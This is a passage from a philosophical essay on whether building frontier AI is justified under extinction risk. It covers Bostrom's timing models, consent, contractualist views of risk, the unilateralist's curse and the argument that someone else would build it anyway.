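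If Compton did set a limit of three in a million, he was willing to accept about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of some 2.3 billion people. A's estimate is more than 300 times that limit, and C's and D's estimates are each 50,000 times as high as the limit. According to Buck, Compton also thought it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, so he did not think even the danger of losing the war could justify a larger risk.

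Some researchers want AI companies to make a similar calculation. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* describes such a proposal by the physicist Max Tegmark, who calculated a 90% chance that highly advanced AI would threaten humanity. But nobody has a theory of AI as well tested as the physics that Bethe used. A and C would start from different assumptions and get different answers. Companies could still set a limit on the risk they will accept before they know the result, as Compton reportedly did. That would make it harder to raise the limit once a valuable system is ready.

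### Could the benefits justify the risk?

Taking even a very large risk is not reckless if something justifies it. The code's official commentary gives the example of a surgeon who performs an operation that will probably kill the patient, but who reasonably thinks the patient has no other, safer chance. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make, because everyone alive will die anyway without some great medical advance.

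His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

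(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. With C's 15% risk, people could expect to live another 1,190 years on average, almost thirty times as many as without superintelligence.

The result depends on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence raised their remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. If it added just five years, the limit would be 11%, and C's risk would be too high.

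The simple model also leaves out the option of waiting, which may be the "safer chance" that the surgeon's patient lacked. Bostrom's next model includes it. Let p be the risk if the launch happened today, r the rate at which safety research lowers that risk, m₀ the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate afterwards. The delay that gives people the most expected years of life is

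t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this comes out negative. Put simply, it is worth waiting as long as another year of safety research saves more life than people lose by waiting.

Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% a year, the constant death rate at which people live another 40 years on average. But only about 0.76% of people die each year, because most people are fairly young. His model therefore makes a short delay look more than three times as deadly as it would be, which can change the answer for someone with C's estimate.

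The answer changes again if the aim is for humanity to survive in the long run. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger from AI against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. According to Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when another year of waiting would add as much risk from other sources as it would remove from AI. The table shows how long to wait if launching AI today would carry a 15% risk. The last row uses an illustrative 0.1% annual chance of extinction from other dangers.

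| Aim and yearly cost of waiting | AI risk falls by 10% a year | AI risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Most years of life for people alive today; 2.5% die each year | Launch at once | 2.1 years |
| Most years of life for people alive today; 0.76% die each year | 8.6 years | 3.9 years |
| Long-term survival of humanity; 0.1% yearly risk from other dangers | 26 years | 6.7 years |

If the risk is only 0.1%, as A thinks, launching at once is best in all six cases. So if A is right about the risk and superintelligence would bring benefits this large, A's work is easy to justify. C cannot justify an immediate launch so easily, because even when only people alive today count, whether to launch at once depends on how fast safety research is progressing and how many people die in the meantime.

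One of Bostrom's refinements is a discount rate, which gives less weight to years of life in the distant future. If the risk is 50% and safety research makes no progress, a 3% discount rate changes his answer from launching at once to never launching. Another refinement allows for risk aversion, since few people would toss a coin to decide whether to double their remaining lifespan or die immediately. He also notes that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose.

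In a later model, safety research speeds up once a system is ready to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself. Progress slows after they solve the easier problems. Under these assumptions, it is in many cases best to develop the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before releasing it fully, a policy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety tests can help decide when to end the pause. An engineer who uses this argument to justify working fast needs good reason to believe that the company will really pause, and that it will wait longer if the tests go badly.

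### Objections to the model

Bostrom does not claim that a 97% risk is acceptable or that his models support any particular policy. The models leave out future generations, a restriction he says he would not endorse all things considered. He also lists many ways an attempt to pause AI could go wrong, such as by driving the work underground or into the military.

The statistician Olle Häggström finds these disclaimers inadequate. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and postpone the one that includes future generations. It is fair to worry that policymakers will remember the paper's conclusion and forget its limits. But a builder who treats the 97% as permission is using it in a way that Bostrom rejects, and so can hardly blame him.

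Häggström also objects that the model measures lifespan and well-being but leaves out much of what people want. He suspects that most ordinary people would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey, and people's answers would probably vary with age and health. But people would quite plausibly demand much better odds than the simple model requires, as Bostrom's own coin-toss example suggests. Häggström adds that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's people.

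In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to justify gambling humanity's survival on slim hopes of immortality. Others replied that most people care much more about living relatives than about distant descendants. Both points can be true, because people may care most about those they know and still think it would be terrible for humanity to end.

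Another reader found a disturbing implication of Bostrom's note that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. Suppose superintelligence were certain to kill 97% of people, about 8 billion, and give the remaining 246 million another 1,400 years each. The simple model rates this about the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies, and slightly better than leaving things as they are. Most of us would think it monstrous to accept this, although, unlike extinction, it would leave survivors who could have children.

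Bostrom answered that going out and killing people at random may be morally different from allowing technology to advance. The distinction is reasonable, but it is a better defense for governments that decline to stop AI than for the people who build it, because builders are not just allowing the technology to advance.

The model also counts only deaths. If people permanently lost control of the future but lived long, comfortable lives, the outcome would count as a success in the model, though many people would call it a catastrophe. A builder who uses the model therefore needs a separate argument about how bad losing control would be.

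If the benefits justify the risk, they may justify D's work as well as C's. D would then have done nothing wrong. But D never considered those benefits, and was willing to help endanger everyone for a salary. We could still blame D for that, just as we would blame Dorfman for trying to poison his wife with what turned out to be sugar.

### How strong the evidence must be

William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning, became concerned about such justifications while the company was drafting safety rules. The draft did not say whether OpenAI would release systems in its most dangerous category, which could threaten all of humanity. A senior executive asked Saunders whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several others argued against leaving that option open, and OpenAI committed to not releasing such systems unless it could make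 them safer.

The experience led Saunders to write a set of principles for people who are racing to build advanced AI. One is that they should not impose significant risks on others without "overwhelming evidence of net benefit". They should also have a way out of the race, keep checking how far ahead their rivals really are, and seriously try alternatives. The remaining principles concern legitimate authority, accountability, and noticing when they cannot live up to their own standards.

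Saunders first suggested that an action's benefits might have to be ten times its harms. One critic replied that this would severely hinder many responsible people. Saunders then replaced the tenfold margin with a standard closer to being 95% sure that the action does more good than harm, after allowing for one's own bias.

The second version is better because requiring 95% confidence makes the builder examine the assumptions behind the expected benefit. In Bostrom's simple model, a launch with a 15% risk of extinction multiplies life expectancy by almost thirty, so even a strict ratio would permit it if the builder may assume 1,400-year lifespans. But nobody knows whether superintelligence would cure ageing, and a builder who dismisses extinction as too speculative cannot treat those lifespans as established fact.

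Many people like C would fail this standard. The Anthropic researcher, for example, was at most 75% sure that their own work helped. Andreessen would object that delay can kill people too, and that nobody demands 95% confidence before delaying. But there is a good reason to demand less confidence before delaying. If a delay turns out to be a mistake, people can still launch superintelligence later, whereas nobody can undo extinction. Those who die during the delay cannot be brought back either, so this reason supports waiting only while waiting makes the launch appreciably safer.

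### Is honest worry worse than complacency?

The computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that systems like today's can end humanity, yet he condemns the people who build them. The day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Newport argued in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that the real danger comes from a narrow kind of AI agent. An agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action and carries it out. The agents that worry him have hacking tools and few safety checks, and run for days without supervision. He does not believe such agents can become superintelligent on their own, but he expects them to do serious harm and thinks companies should stop making them more powerful.

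He is angriest that employees say they may be building something that could kill everyone, and keep building it. If he is right about the technology, they are mostly wrong about the danger, so this part of his criticism concerns what they believe they are doing.

The criticism is fair to D, because someone who believes they are risking everyone's life for money shows very little regard for other people, even if the danger turns out to be imaginary. It is less fair to C, who is there to reduce the danger. Newport writes that Anthropic's employees "declared that they have no interest in stopping", but the posts he quotes contain no such declaration. In one, Evan Hubinger wrote that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. To show that such people are reckless, a critic has to explain why their reasons for continuing are not good enough.

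Newport's argument also seems to give builders a reason to be complacent. B does much the same work as D but has never thought about the danger, and the law generally treats negligence as less serious than recklessness. A builder might conclude that it is safer not to ask about the danger, or to ask and keep quiet about the answer.

Willful ignorance does not excuse people. If someone strongly suspects something and deliberately avoids confirming it, American courts often treat them as if they had known it. B's ignorance is a better excuse if B never suspected anything.

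Keeping quiet about the risk does not make a builder less reckless. Newport complains that the companies are now "bragging" about the danger, but admitting a fear is different from continuing to build in spite of it. Suppose two builders both expect a 15% chance of catastrophe and both work only for the pay, but only one warns the public. They are equally reckless. The warning does not make up for continuing the work, but it gives other people a chance to protect themselves.

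A worried builder can be less blameworthy than a complacent one. If C's fear leads C to do work that makes AI safer, C has responded to the danger better than B, who could have learned about it but did not. But a worried builder who never acts on the worry is more blameworthy than A, who looked carefully and found little to fear.

Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee whom Newport quotes, wrote that senior employees of AI companies are generally more worried than junior ones. If so, condemning builders for admitting their fears will mostly silence those who know the most. The public would do better to ask worried builders what could justify continuing, and to ask confident ones what evidence they have.

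## Deciding for everyone: consent and the unilateralist's curse

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery. But surgeons may not operate on a competent adult who has not agreed, however good the odds. Even if a frontier developer could show that launching a system would lengthen people's lives on average, it would be risking the lives of about eight billion people without their consent.

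Consent can change whether an act is wrong. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) gives the example of borrowing and stealing, which differ in whether the owner consents. A test pilot may accept a 1% chance of dying in a new aircraft, but it would be terrible for an airline to expose its passengers to the same risk without telling them.

### Why we cannot ask permission for every risk

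If everyone had a right not to be put at risk without their consent, driving to work would violate the rights of every pedestrian on the route, and lighting a gas stove would violate the neighbours'. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. The opposite rule, which allows any risk whose expected benefits outweigh its expected harms, is no better. It would let a factory expose one village to a serious risk of cancer to save millions of customers a little money.

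*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways to keep the right without forbidding ordinary life. The first counts a risk as a violation only if it exceeds some threshold. The second lets people impose risks as long as they compensate anyone whose rights they infringe. The paper finds serious practical problems with both, and concludes that the right probably cannot survive unless someone can explain where the threshold lies. Compensation would not work for extinction, because nobody would be left to receive it.

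A might argue that a 0.1% risk is below any sensible threshold. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, so each person has roughly a 1% lifetime chance of dying in one. That is ten times A's estimate of the risk from AI, and nobody asked us individually whether we accept it.

But driving has other features that help to justify it. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, suggests that condemning risks may be too restrictive when people impose them on each other and share the benefits widely. Most drivers endanger each other, and almost everyone benefits from roads. A farmer in Malawi does not expose engineers in San Francisco to any comparable danger, and has no guarantee of a share in what they build. Voters can also change traffic laws after seeing how many people die. A's comparison shows that 0.1% is not automatically too great a risk to impose, but it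 does not show that A's employer may impose it on its own authority.

### Judging by people's prospects or by what happens to them

Contractualism, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon, holds that an act is right only if we can justify it to each person it affects, so a contractualist cannot defend a gamble just by adding up its benefits. If we can either save Ann from a fatal illness or spare a million people a mild headache, we should save Ann, because none of the million has a complaint nearly as strong as hers.

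Contractualists disagree about how strong a complaint is when nobody knows who will be harmed. Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) defends the ex ante view, which looks at each person's prospects before the act. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) argues against this view but explains it with one of Frick's examples. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of complete health and a 0.1% chance of death, so we should expect about 1,000 to die.

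Frick chooses the second vaccine. If only one child were ill, it would be the better choice for that child, and the same is true of each of the million. Whatever happened, we could tell every family that we had done what was best for their child given what we knew.

On the ex post view, which Scanlon originally held, we compare the complaints of the people who end up harmed. If we choose the second vaccine, some child will almost certainly die, and death is grounds for a much stronger complaint than a paralysed leg. On this view, then, we should choose the first vaccine.

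The ex post view is hard to live by. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that principles that really forbid adding up harms and benefits work only in a few unusual cases. Almost everything we do carries some risk to others, so applying such principles to ordinary life would "rule out all action", which brings back the paralysis problem.

Rüger finds a different fault in the ex ante view. Suppose a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose whether he shoots at Zeta's box or at the other 25. Zeta would die because her box is made of ordinary glass, while the others would survive behind thicker glass but be disfigured. Contractualists would spare Zeta. But if the boxes were opaque, nobody would know who was behind the ordinary glass. Each hostage would then accept a 1-in-26 chance of death to avoid a near-certain disfigurement, so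 Frick's view tells you to let one of them die. Rüger sees no reason why hiding the victim's identity should make this difference, and it is hard to disagree.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes that we should discount people's complaints when harm is objectively unlikely, but not when it only seems unlikely because of our ignorance. The laws of physics had settled whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere before anyone estimated the odds, and C's 15% may likewise mostly reflect ignorance about what a particular system will do. If that system will in fact kill everyone, then on this view C cannot use the other 85% to discount people's complaints. The proposal is hard to follow, because a builder who knew which complaints were real would already know whether to launch. But it gives builders a strong reason to reduce their ignorance before they decide.

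### The old, the ill and the young

People of different ages have different reasons to want superintelligence soon. Suppose that it would cure ageing, that launching it today would carry a 15% risk of killing everyone, and that ten years of safety research would reduce that risk to 5%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 99% chance of living another ten years, and an 80-year-old has perhaps a 40% chance. The table shows each person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch.

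| | Launch today | Launch in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 20-year-old | 85% | 94% |
| 80-year-old | 85% | 38% |

The 20-year-old loses nine percentage points if the launch happens today, and the 80-year-old loses 47 if it happens later. Frick's view requires us to minimize the strongest individual complaint, so in this example it favours launching today. Yet anyone with more than about a 90% chance of surviving the decade would do better to wait, and that probably includes most people under 55. Contractualism therefore supports a gamble here that most people have reason to refuse, even though some people turn to it because they expect it to be more cautious than adding up expected benefits.

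The result depends on the cure for ageing. Suppose the choice is between launching today and never launching, and success would add only five years to each life. A 20-year-old with 60 years left would lose almost five years on average, while an 80-year-old with eight years left would gain three. The 20-year-old then has the stronger complaint, so launching is impermissible on Frick's view.

On the ex post view, the old person and the young person both have very strong complaints. If AI kills everyone, the 20-year-old dies because somebody launched it. If the builders wait, many old people will certainly die whom an earlier launch might have saved. Most people would probably say that someone killed by AI has a stronger complaint against its builders than someone who dies of old age has against those who delayed the launch. But that relies on a moral difference between causing a death and failing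 to prevent one, which some defenders of haste reject.

Bostrom argues that a policy that gives priority to the worst off, such as the poor and the ill, would favour an earlier launch. He also distinguishes people's interests from what they want. A grandmother might prefer to wait for the sake of a grandchild who has much more life to lose, while the grandchild might want to hurry for her sake. Häggström, who is 58, does not want to die in an AI disaster before he reaches 65, and finds the case for acceleration abhorrent.

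It is therefore risky to guess from people's age what they would agree to. In a study that Bostrom cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who made decisions on their behalf consistently underestimated how reluctant they were. Builders, who are mostly younger and healthier, could easily misjudge them too, perhaps in the opposite direction.

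People also differ in how much risk they like to take. Scharding (2020) objects that some people could reasonably reject the thresholds that contractualists propose, and suggests using the population's average attitude to risk instead. This would be fairer than relying on people who choose to work at an AI start-up, who are probably more comfortable with risk than most. But a cautious person cannot take a smaller share of an extinction risk than anyone else.

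### Who gave the companies the right?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, has defended accelerating AI for the sake of people alive today. In an online discussion about whether to shame people who work at AI companies, he wrote that faster medical progress could save many of his relatives from death or serious illness, and that most people have loved ones in the same position. His support for speed was conditional. He thought it reasonable to support a company like Anthropic if the risk is low or if delay would do little to reduce it. He has elsewhere called the risk of extinction credible, though he thinks it is small.

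His critic conceded that the interests of people alive today might justify some risk of extinction, but condemned anyone who would impose that risk on humanity because they personally found it acceptable. The critic asked who had given AI companies the right to risk eight billion lives.

Barnett replied that all moral decisions rest on what individuals find acceptable, and that he doubted there was an objective morality. Even if he is right, this does not answer the critic, because a builder's preferences would then have no more authority than those of the other eight billion people, many of whom would prefer to have a say.

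He also said that he was a consequentialist, meaning he judges acts by their results, and was not persuaded that causing harm is worse than allowing it. This reply is better because, if allowing deaths is as bad as causing them, people who block AI are also making a life-or-death decision for everyone, without asking the people who are dying. No available policy has everyone's consent. Scher and colleagues, who want an international halt to superintelligence, admit that a halt would sacrifice beneficial AI capabilities and create some risk of authoritarian rule.

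But the lack of unanimous agreement does not give the decision to whoever can build the technology. A stranger who takes your savings without asking has wronged you even if he invests them brilliantly. Henning argues in *Numbers without aggregation* that people affected by a decision about whom to rescue have a claim to a say in it because of what they stand to lose. When people disagree about vaccination or speed limits, we expect an accountable public body to decide, though it does not need every citizen's permission. Barnett's case for speed is a good one to put before such a body, but it does not entitle a company to decide in that body's place.

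### What the public has agreed to

John Locke thought people could consent to a government tacitly, merely by living under it. David Hume replied that we might as well say a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule because he does not jump into the sea. A person who objects to superintelligence has even less choice, since moving to another country would not help. And just as buying a train ticket is not consent to an experimental nuclear engine, using a chatbot is not tacit consent to the building of superintelligence.

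Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs. In the same survey, 65% opposed AI data centres in their community, though mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise (The Star, *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them*, 2026). Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. These answers show a lot of distrust, but they don't show what people think about superintelligence.

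Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken in late May and early June. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Although the title suggests that these voters are indifferent, some may feel powerless or may have given an answer they don't fully believe, and neither would amount to consent.

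Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 US adults commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. According to a comment on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), almost two-thirds opposed developing superhuman AI before it is proven safe, and only 5% supported the status quo of "fast, unregulated development". If respondents saw that wording, it probably put some of them off. People might also answer differently if the question mentioned a cure for ageing as a possible benefit.

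All these surveys questioned Americans, who make up about 4% of the people at risk. Polls can show that a company lacks public support, but even a favourable poll would not give it permission. People who answer a question on the phone have not had the risks explained to them, and they have not agreed to be bound by the result.

The same institute published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. In its announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute complained that companies were proceeding without broad public consent. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and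 public figures from the political left and right.

The list of names is good evidence that opposition extends beyond one party or profession. But the 50,000 signatories chose themselves and are only about one in every 160,000 people alive, so the list doesn't show how many people agree. The statement's most important contribution to the question of consent is its second condition, under which A's company would need public support even if A proved to every scientist that the risk was tiny. But the statement doesn't specify whose support would count or how to measure it.

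Unlike petitions and polls, elections can give people the authority to decide. But voters choose between candidates who differ on many issues, and the parties may not offer a clear choice on AI. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, said that concern about AI was bipartisan and that the public was waiting to see what politicians would do. The Star reported that the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 US midterm elections to elect AI-friendly candidates and lobby for light regulation.

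So few voters in Jain's poll ranked AI among their top issues that an election result would be hard to read as a mandate either to build superintelligence or to stop. Builders have the same right to campaign as anyone else, but a company has a weaker claim to public permission if its leaders spent heavily to elect the people who grant it.

The law does not settle the matter either. Training frontier models is generally legal, and a builder can fairly point out that elected legislators could have banned it. But legislators often act late. Asbestos, for example, stayed legal for decades after doctors knew it killed people. In 2025 California passed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but the law did not require public approval before training a system. California's voters could not have given that approval for people in Nigeria or Japan anyway.

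This evidence supports the critic's suspicion that nobody gave the companies the right to decide for everyone. People tolerate current AI systems, and many enjoy using them, but no public has agreed to superintelligence after being told what builders privately expect. Builders can at least make such agreement possible by disclosing what they expect. Surgeons have to tell patients the odds, and someone who thinks their work has a 15% chance of killing everyone should not let the public believe it is mainly about productivity.

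### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when several well-meaning people can each take an action on behalf of everyone, and each relies on their own judgment, the action happens more often than it should. This is the problem with an argument a builder might make, that public opinion is often ill-informed and a careful expert who wants what is best for everyone can make a better decision alone.

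Suppose several companies could each launch the same AI project, which would affect everyone equally whoever launched it. Let V be the project's true value to the world. Nobody knows V, so each company estimates it, with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each company launches the project if its estimate is positive.

Suppose that V is −1, so the project would do harm. A company launches it only if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. One company alone would therefore make the right decision 84% of the time. With five companies, all five must hold back to prevent the harm, and the chance of that is 0.84⁵, or 42%. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 58%.

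In general, if N companies can act and F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x, the probability that at least one launches the project is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

With ten companies, P rises to 82%, and with 20 it reaches 97%. None of the companies is greedy or careless, and their estimates are correct on average, but the most optimistic one decides for everyone. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar effect in auctions, where the winner valued the item more than anyone else did and so may have paid too much.

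Bostrom and colleagues give a real example from Australia, where many people in the mid-19th century could have released wild rabbits but almost nobody did. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The model fits a decision to launch superintelligence better than an engineer's decision to take a job, because no engineer can launch such a system alone. It also leaves out profit, which gives companies another reason to go ahead. But a similar selection effect applies to people like C. Those who most overestimate the good they would do at a frontier developer are the most likely to apply, so C should expect their own estimate to be somewhat too high.

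### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. The simplest way to do this is to share evidence and arguments before deciding, although A and C might still disagree afterwards.

Another is for each company to demand a higher estimate before it acts. Its decision matters only if the others have held back, so it should assume that its own estimate is the highest and ask how good the project is likely to be in that case. Suppose good and bad projects are equally common, and their true values vary about as much as the companies' errors. Four companies should then act only on estimates above 1. This reduces the chance that any of them launches the harmful project from 50% to 9%. A project that is as good as that one is harmful, worth +1, still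 goes ahead 94% of the time. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse affects only those who fail to allow for it, though people often think it affects any group.

Companies can also keep their own opinions but act on a group decision. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". The table shows how five companies would fare under different rules, again assuming that their errors are independent.

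| Who decides | Harmful project (−1) goes ahead | Good project (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one company | 58% | 99.99% |
| One company chosen in advance | 16% | 84% |
| A majority of the five | 3% | 97% |
| All five, unanimously | 0.01% | 42% |

Majority voting does very well because neither the most hopeful nor the most fearful company can decide the outcome alone. Requiring unanimity prevents almost every disaster but also blocks more than half of the good projects. The same thing happens on a far larger scale if every person on Earth has a right to refuse a risk, because the most fearful person in effect decides for everyone.

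Scientists have managed something like this before. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss the dangers. They kept to the moratorium until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work. AI companies would find this harder, because they have far more money at stake and some are in rival countries. National law would not be enough either, since the most optimistic government could still let its companies proceed, which is a good argument for an international agreement.

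### Where the remedies fail

The 58% figure depends on the companies' errors being independent. Frontier developers hire from the same universities, read the same papers and poach each other's staff, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. If half the variation in the errors is common to all five companies, the chance that at least one launches the harmful project falls to 41%. If they all make exactly the same error, it falls to 16%, the same as for a single company.

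Shared errors weaken the curse, but a majority vote cannot correct a bias that every voter has. Suppose that all five companies overestimate the project's value by 1 because they all stand to make money from it. Each company is then as likely as not to favour launching, and so is the majority. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) treat this kind of optimism as a separate problem from the curse, and add that majority voting can tolerate some correlation between errors.

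A wider vote might help. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to take an action only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea. This is plainly true of AI, since people who think superintelligence is too dangerous to build seldom run companies that are trying to build it. A vote among the heads of frontier developers would leave out most of the people who decided against building it, as well as the billions who never had the option but whose lives would depend on the result. Outsiders may know less about the technology, though, and if some of what they need to know is dangerous, the experts cannot safely tell them.

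A single person can also block something good. In Norse myth, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, and one giantess refuses. Any one permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can likewise block a resolution. An employee who secretly sabotages a system because they alone think it is dangerous is also acting unilaterally, and should consider why their colleagues disagree. Among a hundred well-informed people, the most frightened has probably overestimated the danger and the least frightened has probably underestimated it.

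*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises the most interesting objection, which is historical. It points to a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that it is far from clear whether the principle of conformity would have improved the past. Much of what we now recognize as progress came from people who defied nearly everyone around them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that people used to be so deferential to authority that some extra unilateralism was useful. Such deference is weaker in modern science, which rewards people for being first, and weaker still in an industry whose investors reward boldness.

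Their hardest case is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it would be wrong, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. The answer may be to count the American public too, since many of them would have wanted to know. Someone who launches superintelligence against the wishes of most people cannot claim Ellsberg as a precedent, because he gave the public information it could use to decide about the war, whereas they would permanently take a decision away from the public.

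## The argument that someone else would build it anyway

Builders who lack the public's permission often reply that refusing to build would make the public no safer, because someone else would create the same technology, perhaps with less care. This is a claim of replaceability: another person or company would do the work with much the same result.

People use this argument to make different claims. An engineer may mean that another engineer would take the job, while an executive may mean that another company would take the lead. Others mean that the technology is coming whatever anyone does. One of these claims can be true while the others are false. A company might replace an engineer within a week but have no rival less than five years behind it. Or ten companies might be so close together that one company's withdrawal would make no difference, while a treaty could still stop all ten.

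### Another employee would take the job

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the standard example in 1973. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He has small children, poor health and no job. An older colleague can get him a post at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the research will continue without George, and that the post will otherwise go to a man who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the work with more zeal.

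If only results matter, George should obviously accept, because his family would have an income and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams thought this answer far too quick. He argued that each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions, different from our responsibility for what other people do after we refuse. George has built part of his life around opposing such weapons, and Williams thought that requiring him to drop this commitment whenever other people's plans make it convenient would be an attack on his integrity.

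C's position is much like George's, except that George would help mainly by working without enthusiasm. An AI company would soon notice an engineer who did that, so C has to help by being good at the job.

An engineer who says that someone else would do the work anyway is right only if the employer can quickly find someone about as good. The claim is false if vacancies stay open for months or if the second-best candidate is much worse than the first. High pay is some evidence that good substitutes are scarce. In 2025 a commenter on LessWrong reported that Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year. The company would have little need to offer that much if many equally able people were applying.

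Replaceability is also a matter of degree. When one willing worker withdraws, pay rises slightly. That attracts other workers, but it also leads employers to hire a little less. Let s be the percentage by which the supply of workers grows when pay rises by 1%, and d the percentage by which hiring shrinks. In a simple competitive market, one person's withdrawal reduces total employment by

d / (s + d)

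of a job. If s and d are equal, half a job disappears. If supply responds three times as strongly as hiring, a quarter of a job does. If the skill is so rare that higher pay attracts almost nobody, the industry loses nearly a whole worker. So a famous researcher has a much weaker claim to be replaceable than a junior engineer.

The same reasoning limits the good that C can claim to do. If someone else would do the harmful parts of C's job equally well, they might do the safety work equally well too. C can claim to improve the outcome only if C differs from the next candidate in a way that matters, as George does.

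### Whether an act matters if it makes no difference

Glover (1975) observed in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* that most of us are not inclined to take the argument "someone else will" very seriously, but that it is hard to refute if we judge acts by the difference they make to results. He also examined a related excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter.

In Glover's best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. On the first raid, each bandit steals one bowl and plainly harms someone. On the second, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has taken enough from anyone for the victim to notice. Glover thought it absurd to call the second raid harmless. He proposed that where harm builds up by degrees, we should hold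 each person responsible for a fraction of it, even if that fraction is too small to perceive.

This does not cover harms that occur only when enough people have acted. Shelly Kagan addressed those in 2011 by considering expected harm. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he sells 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more birds, so on average each purchase adds one chicken to his orders. Kagan argued that every case of joint harm must work like this, because a large harm could not arise if no single act ever made anything worse.

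Nefsky, who calls this the problem of collective harm, rejects that last step. Removing one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing all of them does. A thousand tiny increases in an electric current might likewise turn comfort into agony, although no single increase made the victim feel worse. Kagan's defenders reply that some increase must have made the difference, even if nobody can tell which. Gunnemyr also objects that there may be a threshold nobody can perceive. On Kagan's assumption that only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing such a threshold need not cause any harm that counts.

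These puzzles are less troubling for AI. Extinction either happens or does not, and an engineer's work can make it slightly more likely without anyone feeling the change. Budolfson's (2018) objection to the appeal to expected consequences, in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, is more useful to builders. Kagan's calculation works only if each customer has about a 1-in-25 chance of triggering an order. Real supply chains have slack, and if the butcher routinely throws away unsold chickens, the chance may be far smaller. Likewise, if the delivery of computer chips determines when a training run starts, one missing engineer may not delay it. But a builder would need evidence of such slack, and employers who pay engineers half a million dollars do not seem to think they have much.

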